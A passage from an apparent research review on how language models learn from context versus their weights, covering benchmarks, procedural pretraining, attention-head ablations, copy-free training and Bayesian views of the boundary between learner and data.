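Some of this gain may come from learning what scores well on CL-bench. The documents cover 16 of its 18 topics, and the reinforcement learning used CL-bench's instructions for the judge. But the model also improved on other tests, including a test of long-document understanding, where its score rose from 62.6 to 69.8. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring each rule from a few examples, the score rose from 47.4 to 63.8 after the first stage but fell to 51.8 after reinforcement learning. Training can therefore improve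 a model's use of context, but different forms of in-context learning don't always improve together.

### Training models to learn from their own attempts

An agent in a new environment often has to find the information it needs by trial and error, rather than being given it in documents. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained language models to do this with a method they call ORBIT. The model plays the same game three times in a row. Each attempt, or episode, starts from the beginning, but the record of earlier attempts stays in the context. The reward is the number of successes across all three, so the model can gain by using an early attempt to gather information, even if that attempt fails.

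The training games were rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and a simplified Blackjack. The group then tested the models on two other games, with 256 versions of each. One was a maze that the model had to find its way through while seeing only the neighbouring squares. The other was Mastermind, in which it had to work out a three-digit code within three guesses, with feedback after each.

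The most useful comparison was with a model that the group trained on the same games but rewarded for single episodes. This separates the effect of learning across attempts from the effect of general practice on games. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, succeeded in its third episode.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 22% | 27% |
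| Reward for single episodes | 45% | 21% |
| Reward across three episodes (ORBIT) | 55% | 59% |

The ORBIT model improved from one episode to the next in both games. The model rewarded for single episodes soon stopped improving, and in Mastermind it ended up doing worse than the untrained model. After a failed first attempt at a maze, the ORBIT model visited an average of 4.7 new squares in its second, compared with 1.6 for the untrained model. Exploration explains only part of its advantage, since the model rewarded for single episodes visited almost as many, 4.1.

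After ORBIT training, a larger model, Qwen3-14B, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on average across the two games. But the comparison of model sizes used the version of each model that scored best on the test games during training, which probably inflates the result. The 8B figures in the table come from the end of training and don't have this problem. The study is still small, with five training games, two test games and only three episodes, because the models' context could hold at most 32,768 tokens.

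Current frontier models also improve somewhat with experience. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), Claude Opus 5's completion score rose from 42.2% in the first trial to 47.7% in the second, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 27.8% to 33.2%. Extra computation may explain part of Opus 5's gain, since it used 381 million tokens in the first trial and 521 million in the second. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests whether systems improve over sequences of related tasks. In June 2026, plain in-context learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first on its leaderboard, slightly ahead of the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

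### New facts and old skills

Current models take new information from their context, since they solve almost none of the CL-bench tasks without it. But how they use that information depends on skills they already have. Dou and colleagues say that their benchmark puts new knowledge in the context and relies on the model's existing reasoning abilities. A model that decides a case under invented laws has to read those laws, but it already knows how courts apply a statute. Lin and colleagues tested Qwen3 on games left out of its added training, though it has almost certainly read about mazes and Mastermind. It could not have known the particular maze or code, however, so improvement over three attempts at the same one is evidence of learning.

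Whether this counts as recognition or learning depends partly on how one defines the task. The network trained on coins of every bias learned in training to predict coin flips, and it learns each coin's bias from that coin's flips. Similarly, a model given reviews labelled "foo" and "bar" may recognise sentiment classification and learn the new labels from the prompt. A model might also handle a new task by recognising several familiar parts and combining them. The Bayesian account is consistent with all of these cases, so evidence that a model is inferring a hidden task does not show that the task was in its training data.

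Removing the document shows whether a model needs the information in it, but not how the model uses that information. Tasks in which a model has to discover a rule are more informative. In CL-bench's category of such tasks, models analyse data or explore a simulated environment. They solved 11.8% of these tasks on average, about six percentage points less than in the other categories. Recall may help even here. For example, one task uses measurements of electrons moving in a magnetic field, and many textbooks cover the relevant physics. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experiments but 16.8% of those based on observations. Familiar scientific laws might explain some of that difference, but the experiments may also be easier to analyse.

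Wrong answers are equally hard to interpret. If a document changes a scientific definition and the model uses the real one, recall has probably overridden the context. If the model uses the new definition but leaves out a required phrase, it has learned the content but failed to apply a rule. CL-bench counts both as failed tasks. In small transformers, recall and in-context learning can compete directly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* that this is because the network represents the context and the query in the same space. A clearer test for large models would use true, altered and invented versions of the same document and record which version each answer follows. This would apply the method of the label experiments to the kind of material that models now read.

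## Whether learning ability can be trained or removed apart from knowledge

Ordinary text teaches a model facts and ways of learning at the same time. To separate the two, some researchers train networks on data that contains no facts and check whether the networks learn better afterwards. Others remove a network's ability to use its context and check whether it keeps its knowledge. If either method separated the two completely, developers could choose what a model knows independently of how well it learns.

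### Cellular automata before text

A cellular automaton, such as Conway's Game of Life, is a grid of cells that all update together, each according to its own state and the states of its neighbours. In a neural cellular automaton, the update rule is a small neural network, so choosing random weights for the network creates a new rule. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sequences from such automata before any other data.

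Their grids have 12 rows and 12 columns, and each cell is in one of ten states. For each training sequence, the program picks a random rule and a random starting grid, runs the automaton, and writes out the successive grids as tokens. Each token stands for a block of four cells, so there are 10,000 possible tokens and each grid takes 36. The program discards sequences that are too regular, meaning those that gzip, a standard compression tool, can shrink to half their size or less. A transformer then learns to predict the next token, as it would with text.

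Every sequence has its own rule, so remembering rules from other sequences helps little. The model has to work out from the first few grids how a cell's next state depends on its neighbourhood, and apply that rule to the latest grid. Looking up earlier cases isn't enough, because a neighbourhood of nine cells has a billion possible arrangements and even the longest sequences show only about 7,500 cell updates. The task resembles the coin example, with a hidden rule in place of a hidden bias, but it is much harder.

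Lee and colleagues trained models on 164 million automaton tokens, reset only the weights tied to particular tokens, and then trained the models on ordinary text or code. The table shows the final perplexity of models with 1.6 billion weights. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| First training data | Web text | Mathematical text | Code |
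|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Cellular automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Nested brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| Web text (C4) | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |

Training on the automata lowered perplexity on web text by about 6%. On another collection of web pages, the reduction was 4% for this model and 6% for one with 3 billion weights. The larger model also reached its counterpart's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast, even counting the automaton tokens.

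In another comparison, Lee and colleagues first trained the rival model on 1.6 billion tokens of text, about ten times the amount of automaton data, and let it keep its token weights. The automaton-trained model still ended with 5% lower perplexity. The main training already included about 9 billion tokens of web text, so a little more text at the start added almost nothing, as the last row of the table shows. The model learned something from the automata that it learned less well from text, but every model in the study still got its knowledge of language from text. Lee and colleagues leave open whether automata could replace text on a large scale.

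The automata might have helped only by giving the weights a better starting scale. To check, the group started a 400-million-weight model from random weights with the same simple statistics as the automaton-trained ones. Its perplexity was 17.77, hardly better than the 17.83 of a model with an ordinary start, while the model first trained on automata reached 16.32. A hand-designed starting point that imitates the attention patterns of trained transformers did no better than the random weights with matched statistics.

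The gains in reasoning were modest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the automaton-trained model solved 37.9% of problems in at least one of 32 attempts, compared with 36.6% for the model without automata. On the general reasoning test BigBench-Lite, it solved 36.5% with four attempts, compared with 25.9%, but did no better with a single attempt. It also did not do significantly better on one coding test. These scores don't directly measure how well a model learns a new task from its prompt, and the group had trained the models on examples from GSM8K and BigBench-Lite before testing them.

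A smaller experiment tests learning without content more directly. The researchers recoded web text by replacing each distinct token with one from the automaton vocabulary, which kept the patterns of order and repetition but removed the words. They then tested how well a model trained only on automata could predict the recoded text. Its predictions improved early in training but later got worse, presumably because the model was adapting to features that only automata have.

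Automaton training also increased the number of heads that match repeated patterns, as induction heads do, to 22 times the number in untrained networks. The test counted any head that scored higher than 99% of untrained heads, so roughly a fifth of all heads in the trained models qualified. Automata that produce hard-to-compress sequences helped most with web text, and those that produce more regular sequences helped most with code, which is itself much more regular than web text.

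### Brackets, sorting and text without names

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, tried simpler data, including sorted lists, lists with the repeats removed, and balanced brackets. They began with tiny two-layer transformers, training them first on one such procedure and then on a test task. In one test of recall from context, the network read 30 markers, each followed by a value, and then had to give the value for one of the markers. Networks trained only on this task reached about 10% accuracy, while those first trained on nested brackets reached 98%.

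When the group shuffled the tokens within each procedural sequence, which keeps their frequencies but destroys their order, the benefit disappeared, so the networks must have learned something from the structure of the sequences. Closing a bracket correctly requires finding the most recent one still open, which may be why brackets help with recall. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, found that brackets that had to match but not nest did not help. The group has no explanation for the difference.

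Jiang and colleagues found that 2.1 million tokens of procedural data, equal to only 0.1–0.3% of the ordinary data, improved larger models' training on web text, code and mathematics problems. With a short procedural stage, models needed 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to reach the usual loss. Adding more procedural data did not always increase the benefit. The improvement persisted in models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

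Unlike with the automata, a network trained on these procedures never has to infer the rule. A sorting sequence always requires sorting, so the network can store that rule in its weights. It still gets practice at finding, comparing and moving items in its context, which a learning procedure also needs. The study is therefore better evidence that training without factual content can teach the parts of an inner learner than that it can teach a complete one.

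Researchers can also keep real text and remove most of its facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on text with anonymised names. One with 1.7 billion weights answered 3.9% of the factual questions in LAMA, a test of stored knowledge, while the same model trained on ordinary text answered 34.7%. When a supplied passage contained the answer, anonymised training made a model's confidence a better guide to its accuracy. Such a model still learns grammar and the meanings of common words, without which it could hardly read the passage.

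### Which layers carry the benefit

Learning ability and knowledge would be easy to separate if the attention layers did the learning and the MLP layers stored the knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested this division by resetting some of the layers after automaton training and then continuing training on text or code. In both cases, resetting the attention layers removed the most benefit from the automaton training. Resetting the MLP layers improved the model's performance on web text, apparently because these layers had stored details specific to automata.

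Jiang and colleagues found instead that, on natural language, keeping only the MLP layers worked better than keeping only the attention layers or keeping both. With the MLP layers alone, their model needed 42% of the usual web text to reach the same loss, compared with 55% when they kept everything. For code without comments, the attention layers were more useful. Commented code and math problems written partly in words benefited most from keeping both.

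The studies used different data, model sizes and sequence lengths, any of which could explain the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues used sequences of at most 128 tokens, while Lee and colleagues used sequences of 1,024 or more. The automata also require the model to infer a rule from earlier parts of the sequence, which may make it rely more on attention. Testing both kinds of data in the same model would help to settle this. For now, there is no good evidence that learning ability and knowledge are cleanly divided between different layers. Jiang and colleagues point out that MLP layers are thought to store facts, yet in their study MLP layers trained on data with no facts in it still helped with language.

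The parts of a network are easier to study separately when the network is small. Shinnick and colleagues trained a two-layer network to repeat its input and then trained it on the recall task. It reached 18.8% accuracy when they kept all its weights from the first task, but 99.0% when they kept only the attention layers. The attention layers already had what the recall task needed, and the MLP layers interfered. They also combined the attention layers of a network that had learned to remove repeats with the MLP layers of one trained on a simple automaton. The combined network did well on recall, two kinds of addition and sorting, while each original network failed on at least one of these tasks.

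Shuffling the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, removed most of the benefit for recall and addition but only part of it for language modelling and sorting. Some of the benefit for language may therefore come simply from the weights having better sizes, at least in these small networks.

### Removing attention heads

Researchers can remove an ability from a trained model by ablating attention heads, which means replacing a head's output with zero or with its average. Some heads, called retrieval heads, mainly retrieve information from the context. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found that disabling them made models much worse at finding a sentence hidden in a long document, while disabling the same number of other heads had a much weaker effect. In *DeCoRe* (2024), disabling retrieval heads reduced recall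 of stored facts about as much as disabling random heads did.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) measures the separation with a single number:

DS = ΔR − ΔP

When researchers disable the heads, a model loses a proportion ΔR of its ability to retrieve from context and a proportion ΔP of its accuracy on stored facts. A score of 1 would mean that the model can no longer retrieve anything from context but still recalls every fact it did before. Disabling the heads that this study identified severely reduced retrieval but left accuracy on stored facts, such as which country Paris is in, close to normal. This is the clearest case of removing a use of context while keeping knowledge.

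Learning a task from examples takes more than finding a sentence, and researchers have studied it through function-vector heads, whose output seems to represent which task the prompt contains. To find these heads, they average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals. They then insert this average while the model reads a prompt with shuffled example answers. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task.

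*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 language models with up to 7 billion weights. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. Removing induction heads had a smaller effect, and most of it came from heads that were also strong function-vector heads. When those heads were kept, removing the other induction heads from models with more than a billion weights reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads.

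This weakens the case for induction heads as the main explanation of in-context learning in language models. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads affect this measure more than function-vector heads do, except in the smallest models, but that the measure is a poor guide to learning from examples. Ablations in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) had seemed to show that induction heads are essential for few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt attribute that result to the overlap between the two kinds of head.

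They did not test whether the models kept their stored knowledge. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) gives some indirect evidence by comparing the function-vector heads for tasks that depend on the context with those for tasks that depend on stored facts. In two small transformers, the two kinds of task shared none of their top 2% of heads. They shared 21% of their top 10% in one model and 16% in the other, compared with about 10% expected by chance. So the heads are mostly but not entirely different.

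It is also unclear how much of the learning takes place in function-vector heads. Inserting the right vector lets most of these models do a task without any useful examples, so the rest of the network must already be able to do it. A model without these heads may have lost its ability to recognise which task a prompt involves, which is only one part of learning from the prompt.

### Training without a reward for copying

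Ablation shows what a finished model uses, but not what it needed in order to develop. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) instead changed the training, using a method called HAPAX that ignores the model's loss on any token an induction head could predict. If "Orla Fenwick" has already appeared in a text, for example, the model's prediction of "Fenwick" after the next "Orla" doesn't count toward the loss. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens in their training text. They compared the HAPAX model with an ordinary model of the same size, about a billion weights.

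By the end of training, the HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random sequences. The group also trained a third model, ignoring the same number of tokens but choosing them at random. After 5,000 training steps, this model repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The HAPAX model was therefore worse at copying because of which tokens the group ignored, not because it had fewer tokens to learn from.

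The group then tested both models on 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, such as giving Cairo for Egypt after examples of other capitals. The HAPAX model scored 19.5% on average and the ordinary model 20.6%. In some tasks, the right answer can appear among the examples by chance, so a model could copy it. When the researchers prevented this, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The HAPAX model also did slightly better on the tasks that depend on factual knowledge.

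So the HAPAX model lost much of its ability to copy but kept its factual knowledge and its ability to follow a pattern of examples. It also became much worse at predicting ordinary text, because repetition is very common there and the model made less use of it. After 5,000 steps its loss was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the one with random exclusions.

Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads form early in training and that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, so they suggested that induction heads might help function-vector heads develop. In the HAPAX model, function-vector heads still formed and still mattered for few-shot tasks, although only one of its 128 heads became strong at matching repeated patterns, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Function-vector heads therefore don't seem to need many induction heads in order to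 form, though one or two weak ones might be enough. The main comparison uses one training run of each kind, but two further pairs of runs and a larger model showed similar trends.

### Making the weights less useful

Another way to favour learning over recall is to keep changing what a network might memorise. A transformer stores a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, which holds much of its information about that token. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) resets all embeddings at regular intervals during training. The rest of the network then can't rely on any token having a fixed meaning, so it has to infer each token's role from context.

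With ordinary training, the ability to handle unfamiliar tokens appeared and then faded, much as in-context learning had in earlier experiments. When the embeddings were regularly reset, the ability lasted, and accuracy on tokens with random embeddings became almost perfect. But performance dropped after each reset, and when a few tokens were much more common than the rest, the network took nearly 60,000 steps before it relied mainly on context for those common tokens. The resets strengthen the model's ability to learn but weaken its stored knowledge. Resetting the embeddings for only part of the training also helped with rare and unseen tokens.

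Removing knowledge from a model can damage its ability to use context. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) examined unlearning methods, which train a model to behave as if it had never seen certain material. One method, RMU, made a model forget the chosen facts while still doing well on standard tests of its other abilities. But the model then failed almost completely on questions about those facts, even when the prompt contained the answer word for word. When the researchers added a training objective for using context, the model still answered wrongly from memory but could again answer from the prompt, even when the prompt only paraphrased the fact. The damage therefore came from the unlearning method rather than from forgetting itself.

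### What the architecture contributes

In-context learning does not require attention, as the earlier experiments with LSTMs showed. Mamba, a more recent design, replaces attention with a fixed-size memory that it updates at each token. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* applies the same head comparison to Mamba2, a later version, and finds an overlap of 13% among the top 10% of heads. In Hymba, which combines attention with this kind of memory, the overlap is 31%. The separation between using context and recalling facts therefore isn't limited to transformers, but its degree varies with the architecture.

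The arrangement of layers can also change which mechanism a model relies on, even if the models do similar tasks. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer with one that gains layers during training and one that runs the same layers several times. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot learning, consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's finding. But when the researchers removed a larger share of the induction heads, performance fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

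Some designers write the inner learning rule into the architecture. In test-time training, a layer's memory is itself a small model, which changes a little with each token the network reads. In its simplest form, the update is

M<sub>new</sub> = M + η · (v − Mk) · k<sup>T</sup>

where M is the memory, k and v are a key and a value computed from the current token, and η is the step size. The term in brackets is the memory's mistake when it tries to produce v from k, so each update is one step of gradient descent. Take the earlier doubling example, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting memory of 0 and a step size of 0.2. After the first pair the memory is 0.4, and after the second it is 0.4 + 0.2 · (4 − 0.8) · 2 = 1.68. It would answer 5.04 for an input of 3, and more examples would bring this closer to 6.

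In this kind of layer, the learning rule is visible in the code, unlike in an ordinary transformer. But training still determines how the network turns tokens into keys and values, and often the step size and starting memory. These settings determine what the layer treats as an example and what it learns from it. So although the designer fixes the form of the learning rule, much of its inductive bias still comes from the training data.

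Behrouz and colleagues designed Hope, a network with memory blocks that update at different rates, between the extremes of attention, which responds to every new token, and frozen MLP weights. Faster blocks adapt sooner but retain information for less time. Hope also has a component that learns its own update rule. The researchers report promising results on few-shot learning, long documents and learning new material over time. A design like this makes knowledge and learning harder to tell apart, because what the model reads can gradually enter its longer-lasting memory, and training shapes the rule that determines what stays there.

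## What remains of the distinction between learner and data

Researchers can only partly separate a network's learning ability from its knowledge, and training data shapes both, so the boundary between learner and data is less clear than it once seemed. One view is that the distinction fails, because old data produced the rule that the model applies to new data. Another is that it depends on choosing a moment, usually the end of training, and treating everything before it as part of the learner and anything after it as data. A more conservative view is that the distinction still holds for the training process, because people still choose the architecture, loss function and optimiser. On this view, the inner learner is only a trained function whose output depends on its input.

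### A learner made from data

The coin example is the simplest argument that the distinction fails. The three predictors responded differently to the same three heads only because they were trained on different coins, and nobody could find that difference by reading the code. If "the learner" means whatever determines how a system responds to new evidence, then the training data created part of the learner.

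Training data can shape how a model learns without making the learner and the data the same thing. A manufacturer marks a thermometer's scale by taking measurements at known temperatures, but the scale is still different from the next reading. Similarly, an experimenter can change either a model's weights or its context while keeping the other fixed.

A learner also can't come entirely from data, because every learner needs an inductive bias. A trained model can get this bias from earlier data, but an untrained network has seen no data, so its bias has to come from its design and its random starting weights.

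### Moving the boundary

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior from one set of observations becomes the prior for the next. For a task τ and two batches of data, D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub>,

P(τ | D<sub>1</sub>, D<sub>2</sub>) ∝ P(τ) · P(D<sub>1</sub> | τ) · P(D<sub>2</sub> | τ, D<sub>1</sub>)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first two factors multiplied together are proportional to the posterior after D<sub>1</sub>. A statistician can start from P(τ) and treat both batches as data, or start from the posterior after D<sub>1</sub> and treat only D<sub>2</sub> as data. The answer is the same.

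Suppose a coin's bias has the prior Beta(1,1), and four flips give three heads and then a tail. The table shows the results of the earlier formula, (h + a) / (n + a + b), for three different boundaries between learner and data.

| Flips counted as part of the learner | Prior | Flips counted as data | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1,1) | Heads, heads, heads, tails | (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 2/3 |
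| The first two | Beta(3,1) | Heads, tails | (1 + 3) / (2 + 4) = 2/3 |
| All four | Beta(4,2) | None | (0 + 4) / (0 + 6) = 2/3 |

The three descriptions will also agree about every later flip. If the fifth is tails, each gives 4/7 for the sixth.

The two descriptions differ only in the inductive bias they assign to the learner. A learner that starts from Beta(1,1) treats heads and tails as equally likely, while one that starts from Beta(3,1) gives heads a probability of 0.75 before it sees any data. We therefore have to choose a boundary between learner and data to say what bias the system has, but not to say what it will predict.

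For a language model, the end of training is a natural place to draw the boundary between learner and data, because new information changes the weights during training and only the activations afterwards. The Bayesian calculation gives the same answer wherever the boundary is drawn because it uses one exact rule throughout, which a language model may not do.

Dherin and colleagues give an exact way to move the boundary in a transformer. Their result covers any part of the context, so one can remove a part Y and change the weights to compensate:

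T<sub>W</sub>(C, x) = T<sub>W+ΔW</sub>(C without Y, x)

For example, the instructions at the start of a prompt could move into the weights while the user's question stays in the context, and the output would be the same. As before, though, each new query generally needs a different ΔW.

Linear attention partly avoids this difficulty because Y contributes a fixed matrix, the sum of each value times its key, which the layer multiplies by the query. In the earlier doubling example, the keys were 1 and 2 and the values were 0.4 and 0.8, so the sum is 0.4 · 1 + 0.8 · 2 = 2. This number is the doubling rule, and a layer that stored it would need neither example. Softmax attention generally has no such summary, because each score affects the weights of all the others.

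Ordinary training doesn't compute these changes either. In Shen and colleagues' tests, LLaMA-7B usually did worse after training on a few examples than with the same examples in its prompt. In Genewein and colleagues' coin networks, by contrast, retraining the weights achieved something that no prefix could. So although the boundary between learner and data is a matter of choice for an ideal Bayesian learner, in a real model it often matters whether information is in the weights or the input.

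### Earlier training that changes later training

Some textbooks describe language models in a way that is close to the conservative view. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that in-context learning can be seen as activating knowledge from pre-training, since the model's weights do not change. On this reading, a frozen model that completes a word puzzle has only computed a fixed function of a new input. Safety researchers argued in 2020 over whether such functions should count as learning algorithms. They can't be ruled out just for being fixed, because every learning algorithm is a fixed function from data sets to predictors.

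A better test of the conservative view is whether earlier data can change what a model learns from the optimiser's later updates. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) looked for such an effect in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. Suppose a model's training text includes an encyclopedia article and an anonymous forum post that each define an unfamiliar word. A human reader would probably trust the encyclopedia more. The group asked whether training on the two texts would likewise make a model more likely to use the encyclopedia's definition later.

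They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each. Random strings served as aliases for most of the people. Each definition was a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were also random strings, so the model couldn't know from its earlier training what they meant.

In the first stage, 1,000 definitions had one tag and were always correct. If xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answers to questions about xyz were true of Cleopatra. Another 1,000 definitions had a second tag and were always wrong, so the answers about those aliases did not fit the people named in the definitions. Definitions and questions never appeared in the same context, so the model could use a definition to answer a question only if training had stored the definition in the weights.

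The second stage contained only definitions, with new aliases for new people. Of these definitions, 320 had the reliable tag and 320 had the unreliable tag, but this time all of them were correct. Because this stage had no questions, relying more on the definitions with the reliable tag could not lower the training loss. Yet when the group asked about the new aliases afterward, the model more often answered as though a definition were true if it had the reliable tag. The group calls this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later training.

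Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the effect as "small but significant". It appeared in the average over 20 runs, each with its own tags and aliases. The model fitted the text of both kinds of definition almost equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them to answer questions. This difference was larger when the question asked directly for the name behind an alias.

The group also varied how well the tags predicted which definitions were correct. When half the definitions with each tag were correct, the model treated the tags alike. When 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were correct and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were false, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. This is good evidence that the tags' reliability in the first stage caused the difference.

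The second stage also included definitions with a tag the model had never seen, and the model answered the direct question about names better for these than for definitions with the reliable tag. This result doesn't fit well, and the group cannot explain it. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that the model learned to treat two sources differently than that it learned to trust the reliable one more. When the group trained on both stages together, however, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag than on those with the new one.

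The effect became noticeable in Pythia models with about a billion weights, possibly because smaller models often haven't learned the facts about the people that the task requires. A small transformer trained from scratch on definitions of numbers showed only a weak effect. An image-recognition network showed a much clearer one if it had enough definitions to learn from. All the data sets were artificial, so it is still unclear how large the effect is in models trained on ordinary text.

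### How the same update rule can teach different things

One explanation for implicit meta-learning concerns gradients, the directions in which training changes the weights. In plain gradient descent, a training step on a definition d changes the weights from θ to

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ − η · ∇L<sub>d</sub>(θ)

where ∇L<sub>d</sub>(θ) is the gradient of the loss on d. If the step is small, the loss on a related question q changes by about

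−η · ∇L<sub>q</sub>(θ) · ∇L<sub>d</sub>(θ)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and a step on the definition also improves the answer to the question. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and η is 0.1. If the product is 0.5, the loss on the question falls by 0.05. If it is zero, the model learns the definition, but its answer improves by almost nothing.

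Both gradients depend on θ, so earlier training affects each new step. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the gradients after the first stage, before the model trained on any new definitions. The gradients of a definition and its questions already pointed in more similar directions if the definition had the reliable tag. The effect also weakened when each training step averaged over more examples, and it disappeared when each step used almost all of them. Some theories of gradient descent predict this, but the model also did worse overall with such large batches, so the test is inconclusive.

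Another possibility is that the model learned that one tag means "is" and the other means "is not". In a July 2024 summary with the same title as the paper, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov objects that this would explain how a model reads the tags in its context, but not why it would update its weights differently. A third idea is that the model stores every definition and later ignores those with the unreliable tag. To test this, the group recorded the model's activations while it answered a question and tried to tell from them which tag had come with the alias. They couldn't, so the model probably doesn't look up the tag when it answers.

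A defender of the conservative view can reply that people chose the optimiser's equations, which were the same in both stages. If one training step is written as θ<sub>new</sub> = U(θ, d), the update rule U stayed fixed. Only the weights θ were different, and training is meant to change them.

This reply is correct if "learner" means U. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use "learning" more broadly, for how a given network changes when it trains on new examples, which depends on both U and θ. Research on in-context learning, such as *When Context Sticks* (2026), concerns a third process, the inner loop, in which θ stays fixed. Whichever definition is used, knowing U is not enough to predict what a new document will teach a model.

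Many optimisers also carry information from one step to the next. Momentum, for example, uses a running average of past gradients in each step, so the change a new example makes depends partly on earlier examples even if θ is the same. Behrouz and colleagues describe such optimisers as memories that compress the gradients they have received. A defender of the distinction can count the running average as part of the state, along with the weights, and keep the equations fixed. But then we can predict even less from the fixed part of the learner about what the model will learn from the next example.

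Critics can also overstate this. A model that knows French will learn more from a French chemistry textbook than one that doesn't, but few people would say that knowing French gives it a new learning algorithm. Krasheninnikov himself lists how to distinguish implicit meta-learning from more "mundane" generalisation as an open question. But his group's experiment does show that a network can learn which sources to learn from, even when it knows nothing else about the new material.

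*Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports a related effect of tags. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, a transformer learned the useful facts in the rest much more slowly. Adding a special token to the start of every useful document greatly increased how much of their content it stored. Labelling web pages with their domain names has a similar effect. But the useful documents were useful throughout training, so training directly rewarded attention to the token. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment is a better test of whether earlier data can change later learning, because its second stage offered no such reward.

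Much larger models can also respond differently to the same fine-tuning. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model to assign trading ships to routes. Before fine-tuning, they gave one copy documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules and the other documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in later tests, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

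This is weaker evidence that earlier data changes how a model learns. The documents may simply have given each copy a preference that the fine-tuning examples did not change. The preferences were also easy to override. When the group replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the first copy's charter choices fell from 90% to 13%, and the second copy's profit choices from 92% to 46%.

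A Bayesian learner could behave in much the same way. Examples that fit both motives equally well leave the odds between them unchanged, so the learner still favours whichever motive had the higher prior. Examples that fit one motive better shift the odds quickly. Even if the prior odds for the charter were a million to one, 20 examples that were each twice as likely under the profit motive would make the odds about even. Earlier data can therefore determine what a model learns from ambiguous data and still have little influence once the data is clear.

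### Data, code and interpreters

The same file can be either data or code. The Python interpreter carries out the instructions in a file, while a text editor only displays them. A prompt can also have both roles. Film reviews labelled "foo" and "bar" are input to a language model, but they also determine how it classifies the next review. Training text is data for the optimiser, and it also helps to produce the weights that process later prompts.

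The comparison with a Python interpreter fails because people specify Python's rules in advance. A file should do the same thing on every correct interpreter, and running a million programs does not change the rules. A language model's training text helps to determine how the model processes a prompt, so the same prompt can have different effects on two models with identical code. Further training can also change a prompt's effect on the same model.

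Ordinary software separates code from data more firmly than a transformer does. A Python program can load a file as plain text, and nothing in the file will run unless the program executes it. A transformer passes instructions, quoted documents and its own earlier output through the same layers. Training can teach it to treat them differently, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will.

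### Swapping one part at a time

Experiments can avoid some of the argument about words. A researcher can change one of the training corpus, the architecture or the context, keep the other two the same, and give each version of the system the same new material. The useful measurement is how much the material changes each version's predictions, because those predictions may already differ beforehand. The three coin learners, for example, all began at 0.50, so their different predictions after three heads came entirely from how they learned.

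| What the researcher swaps | Can it change how the system learns? | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | Yes, as with different sets of coins | Until further training |
| Architecture | Yes, as with transformers and LSTMs | As long as the design stays in use |
| Context | Yes, for material later in the same context | Until the run ends |

Changing the corpus can have large effects. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) describes Minnow, a method that repeatedly trains a model to use new words from a few examples. Models trained from scratch this way, on about as much child-directed language as a person might hear, learned new words about as well as a large language model trained on orders of magnitude more text. The models differed in more than their training text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, but it suggests that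 how data is arranged can make up for having much less of it.

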